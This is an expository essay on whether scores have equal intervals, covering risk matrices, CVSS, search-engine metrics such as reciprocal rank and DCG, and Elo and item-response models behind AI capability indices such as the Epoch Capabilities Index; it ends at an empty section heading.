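The order of two hazards' likelihood-times-severity products can depend on the coding whenever one hazard is likelier and the other more severe. We can always make either product larger by widening or narrowing the step between the two likelihood codes. If one hazard is at least as high on both ratings and higher on one, its product is larger under every coding with positive numbers. Of the 300 pairs of distinct cells in a five-by-five grid, 200 have the same order under every such coding, and the order of the other 100 depends on the coding.

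*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that typical risk matrices, which are grids that assign priority levels to combinations of likelihood and severity, can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also rank the smaller risk higher. In one example, probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, a two-by-two grid divides each at 0.5, and every hazard's probability is 0.75 minus its loss. Hazards with a loss between 0.25 and 0.5 fall in the lower half on both counts, so the grid rates them "low", although their expected loss (probability times loss) is at least 0.125. The others fall in the upper half on one count, so the grid rates them "medium", although their expected loss is below 0.125. Every comparison between a "medium" and a "low" hazard is therefore wrong, which is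 worse than guessing at random. The example depends on likelier hazards being less severe, which is common because small accidents usually outnumber disasters.

Jonathan Spring and colleagues similarly criticized the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), they objected that its designers had turned ordered categories into numbers and combined them in a formula without adequate justification. In version 3, part of the score is a product of such numbers. An attack over a network counts 0.85 and one that needs local access 0.55, while low complexity counts 0.77 and high complexity 0.44. For a local attack of low complexity, this product is 0.55 × 0.77 = 0.42, and for a network attack of high complexity it is 0.85 × 0.44 = 0.37. If high complexity counted 0.55 instead, the categories would keep their order,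 but the product for the network attack would rise to 0.47, above that for the local attack.

Defenders reply that a rough, consistent procedure is better than letting each assessor improvise, and that most uses only require sorting cases into urgent and less urgent. Cox recommended using risk grids with caution and worked out conditions under which every risk in a grid's top category is larger than every risk in its bottom category. Under these conditions, no top-priority cell can share an edge with a bottom-priority cell. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, adds that the score measures the severity of a vulnerability, not the risk to a particular user, so critics who treat it as a measure of risk are judging it by a standard it was not designed to meet. This answers the complaint about risk but doesn't justify choosing 0.44 over 0.55.

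A stronger defence gives the levels numerical definitions. E. S. Levine (2012), in *Improving Risk Matrices*, argued for logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the probability or the loss by a constant. If every step means a factor of ten, adding the two ratings ranks hazards by expected harm, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Multiplying the ratings is then an error, because it can reverse the ranking. A hazard rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has ten times the expected harm of one rated 2 and 3, and its sum is higher (6 against 5), but its product is lower (5 against 6).

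For version 4 of CVSS, released in 2023, FIRST's designers sorted the possible combinations of categories into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups by severity, and derived the scores from the resulting order. The order is now based on direct judgements about whole combinations instead of a product of separate codes, but a vulnerability that scores 8 is still not necessarily twice as severe as one that scores 4.

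## Whether an evaluation metric has equal steps

Some metrics assign scores to outcomes that have no natural number, such as a half-correct answer. Their averages, like those of severity ratings, depend on how far apart the designer set the scores. The most developed dispute over whether such averages are legitimate concerns metrics for search engines. In 2017 Norbert Fuhr, an information retrieval researcher, put the use of reciprocal rank, a popular metric, at the top of a list of common mistakes. Moffat's *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) reports that by November 2022 the organisers of a European conference were asking senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that included a similar objection.

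### Reciprocal rank and discounted cumulative gain

To test a search engine, researchers run a fixed set of queries and ask people to judge which results are relevant. Reciprocal rank gives each list of results a score of 1/*d*, where *d* is the position of the first relevant result. A list scores 1 if that result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and 0 if no result is relevant.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) takes every result into account and allows for degrees of relevance. Each result has a gain, for example 0 for "not relevant", 0.25 for "somewhat relevant", 0.75 for "relevant" and 1 for "highly relevant". DCG reduces the gains of results further down the list, then adds up all the gains. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) uses a version in which the first two results count in full and the gain of a result at a later position *d* is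 divided by log₂ *d*. A list with a highly relevant result in first place and a relevant one in fourth scores 1 + 0.75/2 = 1.375. Both the gains and the discounts are based on a judgement about what results are worth.

In an example from Ferrante and colleagues, engine A's first relevant result is at position 1 for one query and position 4 for the other, while engine B's is at position 2 for both. A has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5), but B has the better mean position (2 against 2.5). Position and reciprocal rank can be converted into each other and always agree on which of two lists is better. So if the scores only rank lists, the claim that A is better on average is meaningless.

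Which average tracks quality depends on what users lose when a relevant result is further down. If they read down the list until they find one, taking ten seconds per result, they spend an average of 25 seconds per query with A and 20 with B, so mean position is the right average for time spent.

However, many users give up early. With users who read only one result, A succeeds on half the queries and B on none. With users who read two or three, A still succeeds on half, but B succeeds on both. Mean reciprocal rank equals the chance of success when half of users stop after the first result, a sixth after the second, a twelfth after the third, and in general a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) after the *k*th, so that a share of 1/*d* reads at least *d* results. With this mix of users, A succeeds 62.5% of the time and B 50%. If equal numbers of users stop after each of the first four results, the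 chances of success for positions 1 to 4 are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and B leads by 75% to 62.5%. Choosing between the two averages is therefore partly a factual question about how many results users read.

### Testing for equal steps and remapping

Ferrante and colleagues represent each list as a string of relevant (1) and non-relevant (0) results, so four results give 2⁴ = 16 possible lists. A list improves if a relevant result replaces a non-relevant one, or if a relevant result swaps places with a non-relevant one above it. These rules put 1110 above 1101, and every metric they study is consistent with them. The rules don't determine whether 1100 is better than 0111, because the first list has its relevant results earlier and the second has more of them. Different metrics rank this pair differently.

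To avoid favouring any one answer, the authors accept whatever order a metric itself gives. They write down every value the metric can take and check whether neighbouring values are equally far apart. For lists of four results:

- Precision, the share of results that are relevant, can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and passes.
- Reciprocal rank can be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. The gaps are 1/4, 1/12, 1/6 and 1/2, so it fails.
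- DCG with gains of 0 and 1 has twelve possible values, starting with 0, 0.5, 0.63, 1 and 1.13, and fails.
- Rank-biased precision, which gives each position a fixed fraction of the weight of the one above, passes if that fraction is one half. Its sixteen values are all 1/16 apart.

If a metric's steps are unequal, the proposed fix is to sort its possible values, remove duplicates, and replace each value with its place in the sequence. The five values of reciprocal rank become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the new score is the first relevant result's position counted from the bottom. Engine A now scores 5 and 2, for a mean of 3.5. Engine B scores 4 twice, for a mean of 4, so B leads.

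"Equal steps" here refers to gaps between lists, and *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (Giner, 2023) defines the size of a gap as the number of possible results between the two lists. This size has no obvious connection with how useful the lists are. The next example has two more engines and three queries, with DCG as the metric.

| | Engine C | Engine D |
|---|---|---|
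| Relevant results | none; none; 3rd and 4th | 4th; 4th; 4th |
| DCG | 0, 0, 1.13 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean DCG | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Remapped DCG | 1, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Mean remapped DCG | 2.33 | 2.00 |

D leads on DCG, and C leads after remapping. In DCG, a list with relevant results in third and fourth place scores 2.3 times as high as a list with one in fourth place only. After remapping, the first list is four steps above an empty list and the second is one step above it, only because two other possible values, 0.63 and 1, lie between their scores.

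The remapped averages can also depend on where testers cut off the lists. Suppose engine E has a relevant result in first place for one query and none for another, while engine F has its first relevant result in third place for both. E's mean reciprocal rank is higher, 0.5 against 0.33, wherever the cut-off is. After remapping, E leads by 2.5 to 2 if the lists have three results, but F leads by 4 to 3.5 if they have five. The remapping's proponents recognise that each list length produces a different scale and warn against mixing them, but this doesn't help a tester decide which length gives the right answer.

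### How much remapping changed in experiments

Ferrante and colleagues measured the effect on three document collections from TREC, a long-running American evaluation programme for search. Each collection had 50 queries, and the three had results from 129, 75 and 72 systems respectively. The researchers tested seven metrics, some in several versions, on lists of 5, 10, 20 and 30 results.

They first used Kendall's tau to compare how each metric ranked the systems before and after remapping. If there are no ties, tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 1 for precision and for rank-biased precision with a fraction of one half, as expected for metrics that already pass the test. For reciprocal rank, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 with lists of five results but only 0.67 to 0.80 with lists of thirty. A tau of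 0.67 means about one pair in six switched order. Rankings by DCG with the discount described above changed less, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.98.

Rank-biased precision provides the clearest evidence that spacing matters by itself. Changing its fraction from 0.5 to 0.3 keeps all possible lists in the same order and changes only the distances between their scores. Even so, with lists of thirty, tau between the two rankings of systems was only 0.95 to 0.97.

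The paper also applies eight versions of standard significance tests to every pair of systems. On average, the number of pairs whose significance changed after remapping was about 25% of the number that were significant before. On the 2017 collection with lists of thirty, for example, a *t* test on reciprocal rank found a significant difference in 1,517 of 2,775 pairs. Remapping removed 455 of these and added 180 others. These 635 changes are equal to 42% of the original number of significant differences, or 23% of all pairs.

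The average also includes changes that have little to do with uneven steps. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a system finds. Its steps are equal within each query, but their size depends on the number of relevant documents, which differs between queries. Remapping removes this variation, and in one test on recall it added 385 significant pairs to the original 69. For metrics without this variation, tests that rely on the size of differences lost about 13% of their significant pairs and gained about 5%. Tests that use only the order of the scores gave the same results before and after remapping.

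The authors interpret the lost findings as a tendency towards fewer false positives and the new ones as a tendency towards fewer false negatives. But they acknowledge that nobody knows which systems really differed, and without knowing that, the counts can't support this interpretation over the opposite one. The counts do show that many published comparisons of search engines could depend on how a metric's values are spaced.

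### Moffat's objection

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that a metric's values are supposed to measure how much each list is worth to a user. If they do, the uneven gaps between values carry information that remapping destroys.

Moffat's main example is a university with four ranks of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. It employs one, four, three and two of them respectively, so it pays $8,250 a week, or $825 on average. The ranks are only ordered, so there is no average rank, but the university has averaged salaries. Spacing the salaries evenly between the same extremes, at $700, $800, $900 and $1,000, would give an average of $860, which is not what the university pays.

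The same can hold for search. Moffat imagines a company whose market research shows that users would pay one cent for a list with a relevant result in first place, half a cent if it is in second, a third of a cent if it is in third, and so on. Mean reciprocal rank is then the expected revenue per query in cents. After remapping, a drop from 99th to 100th place would matter as much as a drop from first to second, and Moffat doubts that users see the two drops as equal.

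In the 2023 essay, Moffat reports emailing the salary example to Nicola Ferro, who replied that the salaries should not be averaged once we know that the university has no other salary levels. Moffat infers that averaging would become acceptable if $800, $900 and $950 were also possible salaries, even if nobody earned them. This is a strong argument against the equal-steps test, since an unused pay level does not change the payroll. Moffat compares a metric to a ruler, whose marks are evenly spaced although the objects we measure with it can have any length.

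### The authors' response

*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) argues that equal spacing is one of the axioms from which measurement theorists derive interval scales. The axiom, called solvability, says that if the gap between *a* and *b* is larger than the gap between *c* and *d*, some object between *a* and *b* must be exactly as far from *a* as *c* is from *d*. The paper adds that Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense. A good reason for choosing certain numbers does not show that a statement about them stays true under every permitted rescaling.

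This second point is correct, and it limits what Moffat's examples prove. Payroll records establish the salaries, but nothing comparable establishes that a search result is worth 1/*d*, since the market research is imaginary. Moffat accepts that we can conclude little from the mean if we are completely free to choose the numbers, and points to experiments in which people say which of two pages of results is better. These choices can confirm the order of the lists but not the distances between them. Researchers could test the distances by asking users to choose between an engine like A, which alternates between first and fourth place, and one like B, which is always in second.

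The appeal to solvability is less convincing. The axiom helps to guarantee that an interval scale exists and is unique when comparisons between gaps are the only evidence. Without it, many different sets of numbers can fit the same comparisons, as Suppes and Zinnes's example of three objects showed. But other evidence can also fix the numbers. The melting points of metals are not evenly spaced, but we can still average them in Celsius because thermometers give us equal degrees independently of the metals. Money has equal units because any two $50 payments buy as much as one $100 payment.

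Ferrante and colleagues also rely on this distinction. Moffat had pointed out that when only one relevant document exists, the version of rank-biased precision they approve of scores 1/2 if the document is in first place, 1/4 if it is in second and 0 if it is missing. These scores are equally spaced, as are the reciprocal rank scores of 1, 1/2 and 0, whose spacing Fuhr had objected to. Ferrante and colleagues reply that a scale should serve all queries, and that nobody removes a mark from a scale of length because no tree has that height. By the same reasoning, a salary scale keeps its $800 mark even if no professor earns $800.

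They also say that remapping aims to allow meaningful statements about means while preserving a metric's model of the user as far as possible, by keeping the order of the lists, and not to measure usefulness better. But DCG's discounts determine how much better one list is than another, as well as which is better, and remapping discards the amounts. Remapped scores have equal steps if we count possible results. To conclude that one engine is more useful on average, we would need evidence that those steps are equal in usefulness, which is as demanding as evidence for 1/*d*.

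### Permissible statistics

Psychologists and statisticians had been arguing about a more general version of this question for decades. In 1946 Stevens listed the statistics permissible for each type of scale. He held that the median requires at least an ordinal scale, and the mean and standard deviation at least an interval scale.

Frederic Lord mocked this rule in 1953 with a story about the numbers on football shirts, which only identify players. First-year students complain that the machine issuing the numbers has given them low ones. A statistician averages their numbers and shows that a mean that low would very rarely occur by chance. When a professor protests that such numbers can't be averaged, the statistician answers that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

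Suppose the machine held the numbers 1 to 99 in equal quantities and the 25 first-years averaged 30. A random draw of 25 would average about 50, with a standard error of about 5.7, so the first-years' mean is about 3.5 standard errors too low. This calculation is sound, but it supports a conclusion about the machine, not about how good the players are. Ferrante and colleagues report that Annemarie Zand Scholten and Denny Borsboom showed in 2009 that the means in Lord's story measure the machine's bias, for which an interval scale exists. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the story supports Stevens after all. It supports him on what a conclusion can be about, but it counts against any rule that forbids a calculation because of how someone has labelled the data.

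Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson pressed this objection in 1993, arguing that Stevens's types are a poor guide to choosing statistics because the same data can be on different scales depending on the question. Others replied with cases in which ignoring the scale leads to wrong conclusions. In 1987, Helen Marcus-Roberts and Fred Roberts had already argued that whether a test is appropriate depends on the population and the sampling, while the scale determines whether the hypothesis is about the population or only about the numbers we happened to choose. Ferrante and colleagues quote this view with approval.

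A *t* test on two engines' reciprocal ranks requires queries that resemble a random sample, and enough of them for the mean to be roughly normally distributed. A significant result then supports the conclusion that one engine has a higher mean reciprocal rank on queries of this kind. Concluding that the engine is also more useful on average requires the further assumption that usefulness falls off as 1/*d*. The 455 pairs that lost their significance in the TREC experiment need not involve any statistical error, because the two tests compared different quantities, and engines may differ in one without differing detectably in the other.

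Stephen Robertson discussed a real case of such a conflict in 2006. Some search engines use "blind feedback", expanding a query with words from their own top results. Blind feedback raised the arithmetic mean of a metric called average precision but lowered the geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to queries on which the engine does very badly. Ferrante and colleagues report Robertson's view that, without a reason to believe that either version has equal steps, both are equally valid and measure different things. A company can still have a reason to prefer one, such as wanting to avoid terrible results.

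David Hand's distinction between two kinds of measurement helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Representational measurement assigns numbers to an attribute that exists independently of the procedure, such as length. Pragmatic measurement defines the attribute through the procedure and is judged by how well it serves a purpose. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for five signs. Most real measurements have elements of both. Giner describes the search dispute in similar terms, placing Ferrante and colleagues on the representational side and Moffat close to an "operational" view, in which the measuring procedure defines the quantity.

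If a company adopts mean reciprocal rank as its target, averages of that metric are well defined, because assigning different numbers to the ranks would define a different target. But a good score on it gives people with other purposes no reason for enthusiasm. Moffat goes further and requires an argument that the metric matches users' experience. That match is a factual claim, and showing that it holds for the distances between scores as well as their order requires the kind of evidence that representational theorists ask for.

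### Partial credit and penalties for language models

Metrics for language models often contain value judgements of the same kind. Suppose a tester grades programming tasks as solved, partly solved or failed, and gives half credit for a partial solution. Model X solves four of ten tasks and fails the rest, so it scores 0.40. Model Y partly solves nine and fails one, so it scores 0.45. With credit *c* for a partial solution, Y scores 0.9*c*, so it leads only if *c* is above about 0.44.

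If the goal is to measure how much work the models save, *c* has a correct value. If a full solution saves an engineer 60 minutes and a partial one saves 20, then *c* is 1/3. X saves 24 minutes per task on average and Y saves 18. These averages are meaningful because time is on a ratio scale, but they don't measure how much ability each grade indicates. Estimating that requires other evidence, such as the patterns of success across tasks that statistical models of ability are designed to use.

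Spacing the grades evenly still depends on the tester's judgement about how many grades to use. With three grades, a partial solution gets the half credit that the tester started with. If the tester adds a grade of "nearly solved" between partly solved and solved, a partial solution gets only 1/3. Y's score then falls to 0.30 and X takes the lead, although neither model has received the new grade.

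The penalty for wrong answers also sets the spacing between outcomes, and it can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while a more cautious model gets 57 right, gets 3 wrong and declines to answer 40. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *λ* points and a refusal scores zero, the totals are 70 − 30*λ* and 57 − 3*λ*. The cautious model leads when *λ* is above about 0.48. With no penalty, it loses by 70 to 57. If the three outcomes are evenly spaced, *λ* is 1 and it wins by 54 to 40. A penalty of 1 suits a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. A hospital choosing drug doses would need a much higher penalty, and a novelist looking for ideas would probably want a lower one.

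## Ability scales fitted by statistical models

Testers can estimate how far apart AI models are in ability from which models beat which others, or from which questions each one answers correctly, instead of deciding how far apart to place the grades. The estimates usually appear as Elo ratings or as points on a capability index. They depend on a link function, which is the assumed curve relating the chance of success to the gap between ability and difficulty. Different curves can fit the same results about equally well but give different distances.

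### Strengths estimated from wins

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simple formula for contests in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength. If A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The odds that A beats B are therefore *a*/*b*. If A wins 80% of its contests with B, the odds are 4 to 1 and A is four times as strong. Two sets of strengths predict the same results only if every pair has the same ratio in both, which means one set must be a constant multiple of the other. So strengths are on a ratio scale. "A is twice as strong as B" means that A's odds of winning are twice B's against any given opponent.

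Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are logarithms of these strengths. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning, and doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points. The formula uses only the difference *d*, so adding 500 to every rating does not change any prediction. Differences in rating are therefore meaningful, but ratios are not, as with Celsius temperatures.

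The size of a point is also a convention. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) had AI models build interactive data dashboards and used a judge model to pick the better of two. On its leaderboard, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.72, compared with 10 in chess. A 100-point lead therefore means a 56% chance of winning on the leaderboard and a 64% chance in chess.

Results can contradict the Bradley–Terry formula. If A's odds against B are 2 and B's odds against C are 3, the formula gives A odds of 6 against C, a win rate of 86%. If A beats C only half the time, no set of strengths fits all three results.

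Even when the formula fits, the strengths apply to one kind of contest with one kind of judge. Suppose A's work is better than B's in 90% of comparisons. If the judge always picks the better work, A leads by 382 Elo points. If the judge instead picks at random in 40% of comparisons, A wins only 74% of the time and its lead shrinks to 182 points, although neither model has changed. Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a model that beats another at programming contests 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but isn't therefore 1,000 times as good at programming.

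### Abilities estimated from correct answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats each question as an opponent. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability *X* and each question a difficulty *Y*:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(*Y* − *X*)).

This is the Elo formula in different units. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is *X* − *Y*, so adding the same constant to all abilities and difficulties leaves the odds unchanged. The formula also fixes the unit, because one extra unit of ability always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. If a tester can choose another multiplier, abilities can be stretched as well as shifted, so they are on an interval scale.

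A one-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. It raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% on one question and from 88% to 95% on an easier one. We can therefore compare two models without specifying which questions they answered, a property that Rasch's followers call specific objectivity.

Real questions usually differ widely in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, so most applications give each question its own slope.

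### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The logistic curve σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the link function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The formula treats a whole benchmark as a single question. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

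Every predicted score stays the same if we add a constant to every *C* and *D*, or if we multiply every *C* and *D* by a positive constant *k* and divide every slope by *k*. No other change preserves all the predicted scores. If two sets of values predict the same scores, α(*C* − *D*) must be equal in both, because the logistic curve never takes the same value twice. On any one benchmark, the new capabilities are therefore a straight-line function of the old ones. Two benchmarks that share at least two models of different capability have the same line, because two points determine a line. So if the benchmarks overlap enough and the logistic curve is right, capability is on an interval scale.

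On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. o1-mini is therefore 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and this stays true under every permitted rescaling. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's, but that ratio depends on the zero being set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense. If the zero were one unit lower, the ratio would be 1.40. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published index now places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it isn't meaningful to say that GPT-5 scores 15% higher either.

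Letting slopes differ between benchmarks removes the uniformity of the Rasch model. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A five-point increase on the index multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is harder also depends on the model's index score, with ARC-AGI harder at 140 and WeirdML harder at 150.

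### What the link function contributes

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, their abilities are about 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, level with it, and about 2 units above it. The gap between the upper two models is therefore about twice the gap between the lower two. This ratio is different under other curves, such as the normal curve, which comes from the bell-shaped distribution; the clipped line, which rises straight from 0% to 100%; and the complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^*x*), which approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%.

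| Link function | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Normal | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| Clipped line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |

The unit differs from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The upper gap is larger on all four curves, but for other scores, which gap is larger can depend on the curve. With scores of 5%, 20% and 50%, the lower gap is larger on the logistic curve (1.56 against 1.39) and smaller on the normal curve (0.80 against 0.84). Statisticians use these two curves most, and both are symmetrical. *Generalized Beetles*, a tutorial on link functions, points out that on both curves a change in ability always has its greatest effect at a score of 50%, and recommends estimating the curve's shape from the data where possible.

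Guessing can affect the results more than the choice of curve. On a test with four options per question, a model that answers at random scores about 25%. Rescaling the scores so that 25% counts as zero turns 27%, 50% and 88% into 2.7%, 33% and 84%. On the logistic curve, the gap between the lower two scores is then 2.9 units and the gap between the upper two is 2.4, which reverses their order before rescaling. Epoch AI adjusts for such floors, but the adjustment relies on a further assumption about what low scores mean.

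The index also requires every benchmark's curve to have the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis doubts this. For example, if half of a benchmark's questions had a difficulty of −4 and half a difficulty of 4, each with a slope of 1, models with abilities of −1 and 1 would score 48% and 52%, because both would solve nearly all the easy questions and hardly any of the hard ones. On a benchmark whose questions all had a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, the two models would score 27% and 73%. Shifting and stretching a single logistic curve cannot reproduce the first benchmark's plateau near 50%.

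### How much the choice of curve matters in practice

Ho and colleagues refitted their data with a clipped line in place of the logistic curve. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, but the logistic curve did better on the Akaike information criterion, another standard measure of fit. The benchmark data therefore give little reason to prefer either. The comparison did not measure how much the gaps between models changed, and two curves that fit equally well can imply different gaps.

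Lewis, a critic of the index, thinks the link function affects fine detail more than the broad picture. As evidence, Lewis replaced each model's index value with its rank, which discards all information about the distances between models. The ranks and the index values had a correlation of about 0.97, so a chart of progress would look much the same with either.

That correlation still allows large disagreements about particular gaps. The numbers from 1 to 10 also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. The original numbers are evenly spaced, but the gap between the top two squares (81 and 100) is more than six times the gap between the bottom two (1 and 4). A high correlation across the whole set therefore gives little assurance about whether one release was a bigger advance than another.

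Rankings are more robust than fitted scores to the choice of method. Wang and Deng compared eight sets of dashboards, seven made by AI models and one by people. They got the same order using the Bradley–Terry formula, the Thurstone–Mosteller formula (which uses the normal curve), and average win rate.

The design made this agreement likely, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The leaderboard used 3,325 of the 3,360 possible comparisons (28 pairs of competitors on 120 tasks), which is nearly a complete round-robin. In a complete round-robin, the Bradley–Terry order always matches the order of total wins. The choice of link function is more likely to change a ranking when some models face mainly strong opponents and others mainly weak ones. Replacing the judge had a larger effect. On a sample of 560 comparisons, two judge models disagreed about the order of 2 of the 28 pairs.

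### Conjoint measurement

Length has equal units because we can lay rods end to end. We can't combine abilities this way, but in 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed another way to obtain equal units. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors together determine an outcome and a change in one can offset a change in the other.

Suppose a model's success rate depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the questions, and rises with that difference. If model P scores 60% on an easy set of questions and model Q scores 60% on a hard set, the gap in ability between P and Q equals the gap in difficulty between the two sets. If Q scores 80% on the easy set and model R scores 80% on the hard set, the gap in ability between Q and R equals that same gap in difficulty. Q is therefore as far above P in ability as R is above Q. We can conclude this without knowing the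 link function.

That assumption has testable consequences. One is independence, which means that if one set of questions is harder than another for any model, it must be harder for all of them. Another is double cancellation, which concerns how steps add up. The results below satisfy independence but violate double cancellation.

| Model | Hard questions | Medium questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
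| A | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 55% | 75% | 90% |

A scores 35% on medium questions and B scores 30% on hard ones, so the drop in difficulty from hard to medium must outweigh B's advantage in ability over A. B scores 80% on easy questions and C scores 75% on medium ones, so the drop from medium to easy must outweigh C's advantage over B. Together, these imply that the drop from hard to easy outweighs C's advantage over A, so A should score higher on easy questions than C does on hard ones. But A scores 50% and C scores 55%, so no choice of abilities, difficulties and shared link function can reproduce this table.

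Luce and Tukey proved that if the order of outcomes meets these conditions and two more technical ones, suitable numbers exist for both factors and are unique up to shifting and stretching. An order alone can therefore yield interval scales if it covers enough combinations of the two factors.

The Rasch model sets the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty, so its predicted probabilities of success satisfy all the cancellation conditions. Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer argued in 1979 that the model is therefore a practical form of conjoint measurement. The model's supporters prefer it for this reason to models with more parameters, even when those fit the data better.

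This argument doesn't apply to the Epoch index. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 and easier for a model at 150, which violates independence. The index's equal intervals therefore depend on the assumed curve. Testers could instead assemble benchmarks with nearly identical slopes and fit a Rasch model to those. Lewis considers this possible in principle, but warns that it would be circular to discard the benchmarks that don't fit and then cite the good fit of the rest as evidence.

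### Michell's criticism and the Mokken model

Joel Michell has long argued that psychologists assume that abilities have a quantitative structure, with differences that can be compared and added, when they should test whether this is true. Choosing a formula with numerical abilities in it doesn't test this, even if the overall fit is good, because formulas that imply different distances between abilities may fit equally well.

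Lewis reports a puzzle of Michell's about the Rasch model. Suppose testers improve their questions until each one discriminates perfectly, so that every AI model above a certain ability answers correctly and every model below it fails. A model that passes the ten easiest questions is then better than one that passes nine, but the results don't show by how much. The distances came from questions that models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the measurement loses its units as this error disappears, which seems odd.

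A possible reply is that a perfectly discriminating question is less informative, because it yields only a pass or a fail, while a chance of success can take any value between 0 and 1. Lewis notes that this reply works only if the uncertainty reflects how ability operates, rather than noise from elsewhere. Developers of language models, for example, let users adjust the randomness of each answer, and more randomness would generally flatten the curves. A unit of ability defined by those curves would then depend partly on a software setting.

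Robert Mokken developed a model that avoids these assumptions. It requires that the chance of success on each question never falls as ability rises, but the curve relating the two can otherwise have any shape and can differ between questions. Abilities are then on an ordinal scale, because we can replace each ability *X* with φ(*X*), for any strictly increasing function φ, and adjust each question's curve so that every prediction stays the same.

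Lewis sees a dilemma in choosing between the Rasch and Mokken models. The Rasch model has equal units, but they are units of success at answering these questions, which may not be proportional to the ability the questions are meant to measure. The Mokken model is meant only to rank test takers by that ability, so it has no units to misinterpret.

Even ranking models requires that a single ability explains their results, and there is evidence against this. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human test-takers to an index of the same kind. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. No index with a single ability can reproduce both patterns. An index with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better, but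 repeated runs produced different sets of abilities unless the lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability.

A single ability predicts scores better when only AI models are compared. Ho and colleagues found that their single number predicts most benchmark scores well, although Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about recognising places in images. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one ability is enough, using question-level results from more than 4,000 models. Their fitted formula with one general ability gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. Adding an ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%.

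Hardy and colleagues also found that answers to some questions remained related after accounting for ability, contrary to the assumption behind the usual formulas. Near-duplicate questions can cause this, and fitting them as separate evidence gives their shared content extra weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the Epoch index has a similar weakness, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence even if every model's answers stayed the same. An arbitrary choice unrelated to units can therefore change a capability estimate.

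### Data that could test for equal intervals

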